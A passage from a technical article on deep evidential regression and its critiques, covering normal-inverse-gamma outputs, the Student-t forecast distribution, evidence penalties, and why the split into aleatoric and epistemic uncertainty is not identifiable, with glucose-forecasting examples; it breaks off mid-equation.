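The forecast is $\gamma$, which can be any number. The other outputs must satisfy $\nu > 0$, $\alpha > 1$ and $\beta > 0$. A linear layer can produce any number $z$, so the network passes these three through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, which is always positive, and adds 1 to the result for $\alpha$. Raw outputs of 12, 1.85, 1.85 and 3.98 become $\gamma = 12$, $\nu = 2$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 4$. If the network measures glucose in units of 10 mg/dL, the forecast is 120 mg/dL.

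### The normal-inverse-gamma distribution

The method assumes that the outcome $y$ comes from a Gaussian with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The four outputs describe which values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are plausible:

$$
\sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \mu \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\gamma, \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right).
$$

Here $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the inverse-gamma distribution, a distribution over positive numbers. Its mean is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$, which exists only when $\alpha > 1$. The joint density is the product of the two densities:

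$$
p(\mu,\sigma^2) = \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{2\pi\sigma^2}}\;e^{-\nu(\mu-\gamma)^2/(2\sigma^2)}}_{\text{Gaussian for the mean}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\beta^\alpha}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,(\sigma^2)^{-\alpha-1}\,e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}}_{\text{inverse-gamma for the variance}}.
$$

Statisticians like this distribution because it keeps its form when new data arrive. After one observation $y$, Bayes' theorem gives another normal-inverse-gamma distribution with

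$$
\nu' = \nu+1,\quad \alpha' = \alpha+\tfrac12,\quad \gamma' = \frac{\nu\gamma+y}{\nu+1},\quad \beta' = \beta+\frac{\nu(y-\gamma)^2}{2(\nu+1)}.
$$

Each observation adds 1 to $\nu$ and one half to $\alpha$, so $\nu$ is the number of observations used to estimate the mean and $2\alpha$ is the number used to estimate the variance. For this reason, $\nu$ and $\alpha$ are called evidence. An evidential network skips this update and learns to map a window of readings directly to the four parameters, so its $\nu$ and $2\alpha$ represent numbers of imaginary observations.

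Amini and colleagues define total evidence as $2\nu+\alpha$. Meinert and Lavin (2021), in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression*, derive the counts and conclude that it should be $\nu+2\alpha$, which agrees with the update above. With $\nu = 2$ and $\alpha = 3$, the two formulas give similar totals, 7 and 8. With $\nu = 10$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, they give 21.5 and 13.

### The forecast distribution

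Turning the four parameters into a distribution for $y$ means averaging over $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. For a fixed $\sigma^2$, uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise, so $y$ is Gaussian with mean $\gamma$ and variance $\sigma^2(1+1/\nu)$. Averaging these Gaussians over the inverse-gamma distribution gives a Student t distribution,

$$
p(y) = \mathrm{St}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\right),
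$$

where the entries after $y$ are the centre, the squared scale and the degrees of freedom. The t distribution resembles a bell curve with heavier tails, and the tails grow heavier as the degrees of freedom fall.

In the example, the predictive Student-t distribution has a squared scale of 2 and 6 degrees of freedom. Its 90% interval extends 27 mg/dL either side of 120, and its 99% interval extends 52 mg/dL. A Gaussian with the same variance would give half-widths of 28 and 45 mg/dL.

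### Aleatoric and epistemic variance

The law of total variance applies again, with $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ now coming from the normal-inverse-gamma distribution instead of from sampled weights:

$$
\underbrace{E[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}}, \qquad
\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad
\operatorname{Var}[y] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}\left(1+\frac1\nu\right).
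$$

With $\nu = 2$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 4$, the aleatoric variance is 4/2 = 2, the epistemic variance is 4/(2 × 2) = 1 and the total variance is 3. In glucose units, the total variance is 300 (mg/dL)², which corresponds to a standard deviation of 17 mg/dL. The table shows the effect of changing the parameters.

| $\nu$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total | Degrees of freedom |
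|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 4 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 30 | 58 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 60 |

The aleatoric variance is always $\nu$ times the epistemic variance. Both variances become very large as $\alpha$ approaches 1, where a small change in one raw output can change the reported uncertainty by a large factor. The top and bottom rows have identical variances but different tails, with 99% intervals that extend 5.2 and 4.5 units, respectively, on either side of the forecast.

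Tan and McBeth point out that Zhu and colleagues' earlier evidential glucose forecaster computed its confidence bands from epistemic uncertainty alone. In the example, a nominal 90% band computed this way would contain about 71% of outcomes, even if the t distribution were exactly right.

### The loss

The training data contain no correct values for $\nu$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The network has to learn them from the outcomes, through a loss with two terms. One is the negative log-likelihood of the t distribution. With $\Omega = 2\beta(1+\nu)$, it is

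$$
L_{\mathrm{NLL}} = \tfrac12\log\frac{\pi}{\nu} - \alpha\log\Omega + \left(\alpha+\tfrac12\right)\log\bigl(\nu(y-\gamma)^2+\Omega\bigr) + \log\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\frac12)} .
$$

The other term is a penalty on evidence behind wrong forecasts. The full loss is

$$
L = L_{\mathrm{NLL}} + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha),
$$

where the modeller chooses $\lambda$. In a multi-step forecaster, training averages this loss over the forecast times as well as the examples.

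With the same four outputs and $\lambda = 0.01$, an error of 4 units (40 mg/dL) gives a likelihood term of 4.27 and a penalty of 0.28. An error of 8 units gives 7.77 and 0.56. A Gaussian with the same variance would give a negative log-likelihood of 12.13 at an error of 8 units. The t distribution therefore limits the influence of outliers, which is useful if a sensor sometimes fails.

Amini and colleagues added the penalty to keep evidence low where forecasts are wrong. They report overconfident estimates with $\lambda = 0$ and inflated ones when $\lambda$ is too high. Meinert and Lavin give a further reason for some such term, namely that the likelihood alone cannot determine all four parameters. The obvious choice would have been the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a distribution with zero evidence, but that divergence is undefined. Replacing zero with a small number made the results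 extremely sensitive to the number chosen. (Tan and McBeth use a later penalty that does include a Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

The penalty depends on the units of the target. Switching from units of 10 mg/dL to mg/dL multiplies the penalty by ten but changes the likelihood term only by a constant, so a value of $\lambda$ that works for standardised targets may be far too large for raw ones. Amini and colleagues correctly told their reviewers that $\lambda$ can absorb any constant rescaling of the evidence, but it cannot change the relative weights on $\nu$ and $\alpha$, which also matter. For example, no choice of $\lambda$ turns $2\nu+\alpha$ into $\nu+2\alpha$.

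Noise also raises the penalty. If outcomes scatter widely, $|y-\gamma|$ is often large even when $\gamma$ is the correct mean, and training then lowers the evidence. A reviewer objected that this confuses aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. Amini and colleagues responded with an experiment on a curve whose noise was strongest in the middle of the training range, and reported that the model separated the two kinds of uncertainty. But for this experiment they replaced the absolute error in the penalty with the standard score, which adjusts the error for the predicted spread, so the result supports the modified penalty rather than the one in their main method.

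*Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of evidential methods, describes an objection by Oh and Shin to the likelihood term. The network can lower its loss on a difficult example by reducing $\nu$ instead of improving the forecast. With an error of 4 units, reducing $\nu$ from 2 to 0.1 lowers the likelihood term from 4.27 to 2.89 and shrinks the gradient that would correct $\gamma$ from 1.0 to 0.27. Oh and Shin add a squared-error term, which becomes linear for large errors, to keep correcting the forecast. A noise output trained by negative log-likelihood has a similar weakness.

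### Forecasting events

Some recurrent forecasters predict which event will happen next instead of a numerical value. The evidential method for such problems came first, from Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. For $K$ possible events, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each and sets $\alpha_k = e_k+1$. These are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all possible sets of $K$ probabilities. With $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the predicted probabilities and the uncertainty are

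$$
\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.
$$

Suppose the events are low, normal and high glucose. With no evidence, each has probability one third and $u = 1$. Evidence of 6, 1 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with $u = 0.3$. Evidence of 69, 19 and 9 gives the same probabilities with $u = 0.03$. An ordinary classifier outputs only the probabilities, so it cannot distinguish the last two cases.

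For the loss, Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. If $y_k$ is 1 for the event that occurred and 0 for the others, this is

$$
\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right].
$$

The training loss includes a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted Dirichlet distribution from a uniform one. The parameter of the true event is first set to 1, so the penalty acts only on evidence for wrong events. The penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten training epochs, because a strong early penalty could leave the network stuck at total uncertainty.

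Early work kept the evidence non-negative with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) notes that the network then learns nothing from training examples in the zero region, and that most later work uses softplus or an exponential.

Sensoy and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Their predictions for the letters were closer to uniform than those of dropout or an ensemble (several separately trained networks). Accuracy on digits was nearly the same, at 99.3% against 99.5% for dropout. *Prior and Posterior Networks* lists two recurrent versions of the Dirichlet approach, one by Biloš and colleagues (2019) for predicting events that occur at irregular times and one by Shen and colleagues (2020) for spoken language.

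### The original regression experiments

Amini and colleagues first trained small feed-forward networks on $y = x^3$ plus Gaussian noise, with $x$ between −4 and 4, and plotted the results between −6 and 6. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the evidential network's epistemic uncertainty grew outside the training range. With smaller values of $\lambda$, it shrank towards zero there. The growth therefore depended on the modeller's choice of $\lambda$. The plot that shows 0.01 to be a good choice extends beyond the training range, and forecasters usually have no such plot for a real problem.

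They then compared the method with dropout and ensembles on nine standard regression datasets, averaging results over 20 random train-test splits. The table leaves out the ensembles. Lower is better for both root mean squared error (RMSE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL).

| Dataset | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, evidential | NLL, dropout | NLL, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.97 | 3.06 | 2.46 | 2.35 |
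| Concrete | 5.23 | 5.85 | 3.04 | 3.01 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.06 | 1.99 | 1.39 |
| Kin8nm | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.95 | −1.24 |
| Naval | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.80 | −5.73 |
| Power | 4.02 | 4.23 | 2.80 | 2.81 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.64 | 2.89 | 2.63 |
| Wine | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.03 |

Dropout had the lower forecast error on six datasets, while the evidential network had the better likelihood on eight. Amini and colleagues rank their method first on likelihood for every dataset, but they count statistical ties, and ensembles had a slightly better average likelihood on Energy and Power.

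The dropout and ensemble scores come from earlier papers, not new runs. A bigger limitation is that the dropout baseline, Gal and Ghahramani's original method, assumes constant noise variance, whereas an evidential network predicts the variance for each input. Ensemble members also do this, and on the datasets where dropout did worst, the ensembles came much closer to the evidential scores. They scored 1.38 on Energy, −5.63 on Naval and 1.18 on Yacht. Much of the evidential network's advantage over dropout may therefore come from the noise estimate and have little to do with epistemic uncertainty. Dropout with a noise output would have been a fairer baseline.

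In the largest experiment, the networks estimated the distance to every point in a photograph, using more than 27,000 indoor images. The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. The difference in likelihoods was less clear, with −1.13 for the evidential network and between −1.11 and −1.23 for dropout with five or more passes, and standard deviations of about 0.3. On outdoor driving scenes, which were unlike the training images, Amini and colleagues describe the evidential network's rise in uncertainty as on par with that of the other methods. They mention temporal forecasting as an application, but none of these experiments used a recurrent network.

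### The cost of a forecast

On the nine small datasets, an evidential forecast took about 0.9 milliseconds and a dropout forecast with five parallel passes took about 3. The gap was larger for the photographs:

| Passes or ensemble members | Dropout (ms) | Ensemble (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 10 |
| 10 | 37 | 19 |
| 25 | 65 | 45 |
| 50 | 107 | 112 |

The evidential network took 3 milliseconds, so dropout measured 10 to 39 times slower, but that gap includes overhead in that particular program. Overhead must account for most of the 28 milliseconds that two dropout passes took, because two passes should not take more than five times as long as two ensemble members, and each extra pass, up to 50, added only about 1.6 milliseconds.

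The number of passes varies widely. *An Analysis of Temporal Dropout in Earth Observation Time Series* (2025) uses 20 with an LSTM, and *Role-Aware Conditional Inference for Spatiotemporal Ecosystem Carbon Flux Prediction* (2026) uses 50. *Long-horizon Forecasting of Sodium-ion Battery Charge-profile Evolution and Degradation* (2026) uses 1,000 for each input.

For a recurrent forecaster, the cost depends mainly on where the masks act. In the glucose network, the LSTM accounts for more than 99% of the work. Counting only the multiplications by weight matrices, one forecast requires:

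| Method | Multiplications (millions) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 2.442 |
| Evidential forecast | 2.443 |
| Dropout inside the LSTM, 100 passes | 244.2 |
| Dropout before the final layer only, 100 passes | 2.480 |

Tan and McBeth place their dropout before the final layer, so each additional pass repeats only the last 384 multiplications, and 100 passes require 1.6% more computation than one. Evidential regression therefore has almost no speed advantage over Monte Carlo dropout in this design, although it does have one when masks act inside the recurrent layers.

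Evidential regression also requires training with the new loss, and comparing five values of $\lambda$ takes five training runs. Monte Carlo dropout needs no further training if the network was already trained with dropout. At prediction time, a processor that performs 100 million multiplications per second would finish even the 244 million multiplications in under three seconds. That delay is acceptable for a glucose monitor that takes a reading every five minutes, but too long for a self-driving car.

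## What the evidential numbers measure

The formulas for the aleatoric and epistemic variance, $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ and $\beta/(\nu(\alpha-1))$, follow from the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, but the outcomes in a training set cannot determine all four of its parameters.

### Two splits with the same likelihood

The t distribution for the outcome has centre $\gamma$, $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom and squared scale $c/\alpha$, where

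$$
c = \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu}.
$$

The parameters $\nu$ and $\beta$ affect the likelihood only through $c$. If both change in a way that keeps $c$ constant, every possible outcome keeps exactly the same likelihood. All four rows below have $\alpha = 3$ and $c = 6$:

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 2.73 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
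| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 5.71 | 2.86 | 0.14 | 3 |

The epistemic share of the variance is $1/(1+\nu)$, so two thirds of the variance is aleatoric when $\nu = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, and two thirds is epistemic when $\nu = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$. Both pairs give the same likelihood for any set of glucose readings, however large, because the likelihood does not depend on $\nu$ once $\alpha$ and $c$ are fixed.

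The forecast, the total variance and every prediction interval are the same in all four rows, so an evidential forecaster's intervals can pass every test even if its split of the variance is arbitrary. Sharing weights across windows does little to constrain the split, because $\nu$ and $\beta$ each have their own output weights and a flexible network can change one to offset the other in every window.

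This degeneracy is now well known among people who use the method. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle-physics study, mentions it, and *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (2026) finds a similar degeneracy in a different kind of network.

### How training settles the split

The evidence penalty, $\lambda|y-\gamma|(2\nu+\alpha)$, does differ between the rows. With an error of 4 units and $\lambda = 0.01$, it is 0.28 for $\nu = 2$, 0.16 for $\nu = 0.5$ and 0.12 in the limit as $\nu$ goes to zero. The full loss is therefore lowest in the limit as $\nu$ and $\beta$ shrink to zero together, where the formulas label all the variance epistemic. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) points out that this holds whatever the data are. In practice, softplus keeps $\nu$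 above zero and training eventually stops, so the reported $\nu$ depends on how far training has lowered it.

A simplified calculation shows what determines that distance. Suppose that $\nu$ and $\beta$ are already small and that plain gradient descent can adjust the outputs for one window freely. Softplus then behaves like an exponential, and each step raises $1/\nu$ by an amount proportional to $\lambda|y-\gamma|$. Over a training run,

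$$
\frac{1}{\nu_{\text{end}}} \approx \frac{1}{\nu_{\text{start}}} + k\lambda\sum_{s}|y_s-\gamma_s| ,
$$

where $s$ counts the steps and $k$ depends on the learning rate. A low $\nu$ thus records a large accumulated error. Some of that error comes from early steps, before the network has learned the pattern, and some comes from noise that it can never learn. The number of training examples does not appear. (Adam, the optimiser in the experiments below, rescales each step, so the formula is only a rough guide to them.)

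Meinert and colleagues observed this behaviour in the cubic experiment that Amini and colleagues had used. They drew 1,000 points with a noise standard deviation of 3 and trained the network from 50 random initialisations. The epistemic uncertainty was again high outside the training range and low inside it. But the aleatoric standard deviation, which should have been 3 everywhere, peaked at about 0.7.

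The width of the t distribution was nevertheless close to 3, so the network had learned the total spread but divided it incorrectly between noise and lack of knowledge. Since $\alpha$ settled near 2, the figures imply that $\nu$ was about 0.03 even at the peak. The network assigned roughly 97% of the variance to lack of knowledge in a region with 125 training points per unit of $x$.

Meinert and colleagues tracked the outputs through training and found that the errors in the first few epochs largely determined how small $\nu$ became. Where the network learned slowly, $\nu$ fell further. They conclude that evidential regression uses the speed of convergence at each input as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Convergence speed is partly related to the amount of data, because a network takes more gradient steps in densely sampled regions and tends to fit them sooner. But it also depends on the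 shape of the curve being fitted, the initial weights and the learning rate.

The method works as well as it does partly because the likelihood contains $\nu$. When Meinert and colleagues attached a similar penalty to a likelihood without $\nu$, the optimiser drove $\nu$ to zero within machine precision, even for very small $\lambda$. In the t distribution, changing $\nu$ also changes the width, which slows its fall enough that $\nu$ still differs between inputs.

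They next tested whether noise leaked into the epistemic estimate. The data were 1,000 points on a flat line with one pulse at $x = 0.5$, too narrow for the network to fit. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the centre and 0.1 to the right. The misfit was the same on both sides, so a sound epistemic estimate would have been symmetric. With the original penalty, the estimate was asymmetric, as the formula for $1/\nu$ would suggest.

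### Redefined measures

Meinert and colleagues propose reading the same four outputs differently:

$$
u'_{\text{al}} = \sqrt{\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\alpha\nu}}, \qquad u'_{\text{ep}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu}} .
$$

The new aleatoric measure is the width of the t distribution, $\sqrt{c/\alpha}$, so the data determine it, and it is 1.41 in every row of the table above. It also came out near the correct value of 3 in the cubic experiment. However, it is the width of the whole forecast distribution, and it rises wherever the network fits badly. The new epistemic measure is 0.71 for $\nu = 2$ and 1.41 for $\nu = 0.5$, so it is as arbitrary as the old one. Meinert and colleagues say that they cannot fix the underlying problem.

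They also re-examined the indoor photographs from the original paper. On these, the old epistemic estimate was nearly the same as the width of the t distribution, while $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ was less useful. This can happen because the epistemic variance is the total variance divided by $1+\nu$, so the two are almost equal when $\nu$ is small.

An ordinary network with a Gaussian noise output and no evidence parameters behaved similarly. Its predicted standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 training iterations. After 45,000, it was less well calibrated but separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better. The evidential network's success on that task may therefore have little to do with $\nu$.

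### Scoring a distribution against one outcome

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) studied whether a better loss would solve this problem for classifiers that output a distribution over class probabilities. They require the reported epistemic uncertainty to fall as the training set grows and to vanish in the limit, and they argue that the usual losses do not produce this behaviour.

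The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues includes the term $\sum_k \hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)/(S+1)$, where $\hat p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $S$ is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this term is 0.042 when $S = 10$ and 0.005 when $S = 100$. More evidence at the same probabilities always lowers the loss, so without a penalty the loss approaches its minimum only as the evidence grows without limit, even for a tiny training set.

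Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extend this result to regression. It applies to losses that score every candidate Gaussian and then average the scores. (Amini and colleagues average the candidates first and score the resulting t distribution.) For a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, the average negative log-likelihood is

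$$
\frac12\left[\frac{\alpha}{\beta}(y-\gamma)^2 + \frac1\nu + \log\beta - \psi(\alpha) + \log 2\pi\right],
$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. The term $1/\nu$ shrinks as $\nu$ grows, so the minimum again lies at complete certainty about the mean.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs of two of the original paper's three theorems. Both proofs take the entropy of a single point as 0 instead of minus infinity. Shen and colleagues say that one of these theorems, about small penalties, is false. They derive a stronger version of the other, that the uncertainty never vanishes when there is a penalty.

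Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman went further in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), concluding that there seems to be no meaningful loss that rewards an honest epistemic report. The table of four splits helps show why. A forecaster whose beliefs match $\nu = 2$ and $\beta = 4$ expects the same t distribution of outcomes as one whose beliefs match $\nu = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, so both expect the same average loss from any given report. Any report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, but it can be honest for at most one of them. The argument applies to any loss that depends only on the report and the outcome, including the likelihood and evidence penalty of Amini and colleagues.

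### Comparison with retrained networks

Researchers need something to compare an epistemic estimate with before they can call it wrong. Jürgens and colleagues propose a reference distribution, which describes how an ordinary network's predicted mean and variance at each input would vary if the network were trained on many fresh datasets of the same size. A good evidential network should reproduce this distribution from a single dataset.

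Jürgens and colleagues' regression experiment used the same cubic, with 100 training sets at each size of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. The ordinary and evidential networks had one hidden layer of 32 units. The evidential mean forecasts agreed well with the reference, but the epistemic uncertainty did not. With averaged scores, the distribution for the mean shrank towards a single point, and adding an entropy regulariser with $\lambda = 0.01$ did not help. With the t likelihood, the results depended on the run. When they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points, changing only the initial weights, the parameters varied widely.

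The comparison is fair to evidential regression in one respect, since the ordinary network also had to learn its noise variance. It is limited because it needs fresh datasets, which only a simulation can supply at will, and because the reference distribution depends on the chosen network. A network too simple to fit the cubic would give a narrow distribution around a wrong answer. Jürgens and colleagues do not present the reference distribution as the true epistemic uncertainty.

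They also analyse regularisers that pull the predicted distribution towards a fixed one. Such a regulariser acts as an "uncertainty budget", because $\lambda$ sets the total amount of epistemic uncertainty for the whole training set. They prove that for any data there is some $\lambda$ and some input at which the evidential distribution differs from the reference. This result is fairly weak because it does not rule out a better $\lambda$, but a modeller would need to know the reference distribution to find one.

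### Targets that ignore the sample size

For a large family of losses, Shen and colleagues work out exactly what the network learns if it has unlimited data and flexibility. The family combines an averaged score with $\lambda$ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed prior. In classification with log-likelihood scores and a uniform prior, the best Dirichlet parameters are

$$
\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p_k}{\lambda},
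$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of event $k$. If low, normal and high glucose have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.01$, the parameters are 71, 21 and 11, and the uncertainty $u = K/S$ is 0.029. The total evidence is $1/\lambda = 100$ for every familiar input, however many examples the network has seen.

The same thing happens in regression. With the averaged negative log-likelihood and an entropy regulariser, the only terms that contain $\nu$ are

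$$
\frac{1}{2\nu} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\nu ,
$$

and their minimum is at $\nu = 1/\lambda$. The loss in the experiment by Jürgens and colleagues therefore has its minimum at $\nu = 100$ for 100 points and for 1,000. The modeller has in effect typed in the number of imagined observations.

Experiments on image classification agree with the theory. When Shen and colleagues trained four evidential methods on increasing amounts of data from CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a property of the data, changed with $\lambda$. (The dropout spread also has no built-in dependence on sample size.)

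Evidential classifiers often detect unseen inputs well, but the total $S$ can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs without measuring how much the network has learned about either. Shen and colleagues compare these classifiers with energy-based detectors, which train an ordinary classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated outputs is large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones. $S$ plays the same role in an evidential classifier. Training raises it towards a large target at the training inputs, and it may be lower elsewhere. Two results support this reading. Replacing the usual loss with a squared error on the logarithms of the parameters gave similar detection, and smaller values of $\lambda$, which raise the target for familiar inputs, always improved detection on CIFAR-10 over the range from 0.0001 to 0.1.

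### Which results apply to regression

Most of this literature concerns classification, and readers who use evidential forecasters should check which results carry over.

| Work | Classification | Regression | Applies to the loss of Amini and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meinert and colleagues | No | Theory and experiments | Yes |
| Bengs and colleagues | Theory and experiments | No | No |
| *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* | Theory | Theory | Yes |
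| Jürgens and colleagues | Theory and experiments | Theory and experiments | To the t likelihood, but with another regulariser |
| Shen and colleagues | Theory and experiments | Theory for two other losses | No |

Shen and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover the original regression loss, but the minimum of that loss is even stranger. With unlimited data and training, $\nu$ goes to zero and the network's estimated uncertainty becomes entirely epistemic. None of the experiments used a recurrent network, but the algebra concerns only the output layer and the loss, so it also applies to an LSTM.

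### When a ranking is enough

The most common defence is that many applications only need to rank forecasts by uncertainty. If a glucose monitor sends its most uncertain forecasts to a clinician, for example, the scale of the uncertainty does not matter. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains the good results on detecting unseen inputs. Meinert and colleagues regard evidential regression as a heuristic but call it highly valuable for such uses.

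This defence is good when noise is similar for all inputs but weaker when noise varies, because the epistemic variance is the total variance divided by $1+\nu$. Suppose a forecast after a meal has a total variance of 12 and $\nu = 0.05$, while a forecast during exercise, which is rare in the training data, has a total variance of 3 and $\nu = 0.02$. The reported epistemic variances are 11.4 and 2.9. The meal forecast ranks first because it is noisier, even though the exercise forecast has the lower $\nu$. Ranking by $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ would avoid this mistake, but $\nu$ also responds to noise during training and can change with the random seed. Anyone relying on the ranking should at least check that it stays the same after retraining.

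### Changes to the penalty

Meinert and colleagues tried to reduce the leak by dividing the error in the penalty by the predicted width. Their simplest version replaces the t distribution with a Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2 = \beta/\nu$ and minimises

$$
\log\sigma^2 + (1+\lambda\nu)\frac{(y-\gamma)^2}{\sigma^2} .
$$

In the pulse experiment, this made the epistemic estimate symmetric, as it should be, though the estimate varied noticeably between runs. But for a given $\sigma^2$, the loss is still lowest at $\nu = 0$, so the value of $\nu$ depends on how training proceeds.

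Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, address a different fault, which is that softplus is nearly flat when $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the network almost stops learning from that example. They add the term $-\lambda_1|y-\gamma|\log(e^{\alpha-1}-1)$ to the loss. Since $\alpha = 1+\log(1+e^z)$, the logarithm equals the raw output $z$, and the gradient no longer vanishes. In tests that started training near $\alpha = 1$, the network got stuck with the original loss but recovered with the added term.

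The term contains neither $\nu$ nor $\beta$, so it does not resolve the ambiguous split. It also counteracts the original penalty, which lowers $\alpha$ where errors are large. If $\lambda_1$ exceeds $\lambda$, the two terms together raise $\alpha$ in response to an error, which makes $\alpha$ hard to interpret as evidence for the forecast.

Tan and McBeth use a penalty that does select a split. They multiply the absolute error by the divergence from a reference distribution that has the same $\gamma$ and $\nu$ as the network's output, but $\alpha_r = 1$ and a value of $\beta_r$ chosen for the task. Because the two distributions share $\gamma$ and $\nu$, the divergence depends only on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For fixed $\alpha$ and $c$, it is smallest at $\beta = \alpha\beta_r$. With $\alpha = 3$ and $c = 6$:

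| $\beta_r$ | $\beta$ | $\nu$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

At $\beta_r = 2$ or above, the penalty pushes $\nu$ towards infinity and the epistemic variance towards zero. Training also changes $\alpha$, so the final numbers will differ, but the epistemic variance will still depend on a constant that the modeller picks instead of on the course of training. This may well make results more stable, but it does not make the epistemic variance a measurement.

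### Bayesian derivations

In several 2026 papers, researchers try to give evidential learning a firmer basis in probability theory. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, derive the classification loss from a Bayesian update in which one observed label counts as $\tau = 1/\lambda$ observations. The derivation is coherent, but the update uses a single label at a single input and does not accumulate knowledge over the training set. It also gives the same target that Shen and colleagues criticise.

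Liu and colleagues concede the objection that evidential uncertainty does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They call it distributional uncertainty and distinguish it from the epistemic uncertainty that an ensemble measures. In their experiments, it closely followed two standard measures of distributional uncertainty, while ensemble uncertainty behaved differently on corrupted images. That agreement is to be expected, because all three quantities come from the same Dirichlet distribution and shrink roughly as $1/S$, and it cannot show whether $S$ is right.

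The usual classification penalty lets evidence for the right event grow without limit. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by deriving a penalty that restrains evidence for all events and redesigning the final layer to limit it further. But the paper's loss, an averaged squared error plus a divergence from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, belongs to the family that Shen and colleagues analysed, so its ideal output still does not depend on the sample size.

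Both derivations are for classification. For regression, *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, has the network predict a count $n$, a mean and a measure of spread, then computes the four parameters by the standard Bayesian update. The update sets $\nu = \nu_0+n$ and $\alpha = \alpha_0+n/2$, with $\nu_0$ and $\alpha_0$ fixed. In principle this removes the ambiguity, because the likelihood determines $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ now determines $n$ and $\nu$.

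$\alpha$ describes how heavy-tailed the errors are. If sensor noise is Gaussian, the best-fitting $\alpha$ is very large, and the network will output a large $n$ even after training on very little data. *ELECTRIC* treats the usefulness of directly predicted parameters as an empirical question, and the same caution seems right for a predicted count.

### Supplying the missing information

A more promising approach is to give the network information that the outcomes lack. *PEEL* (2026), another CT method, first learns $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $c$ from the t likelihood. It then uses simulated measurement noise to teach a separate output the aleatoric variance $a$, and recovers the rest by algebra:

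$$
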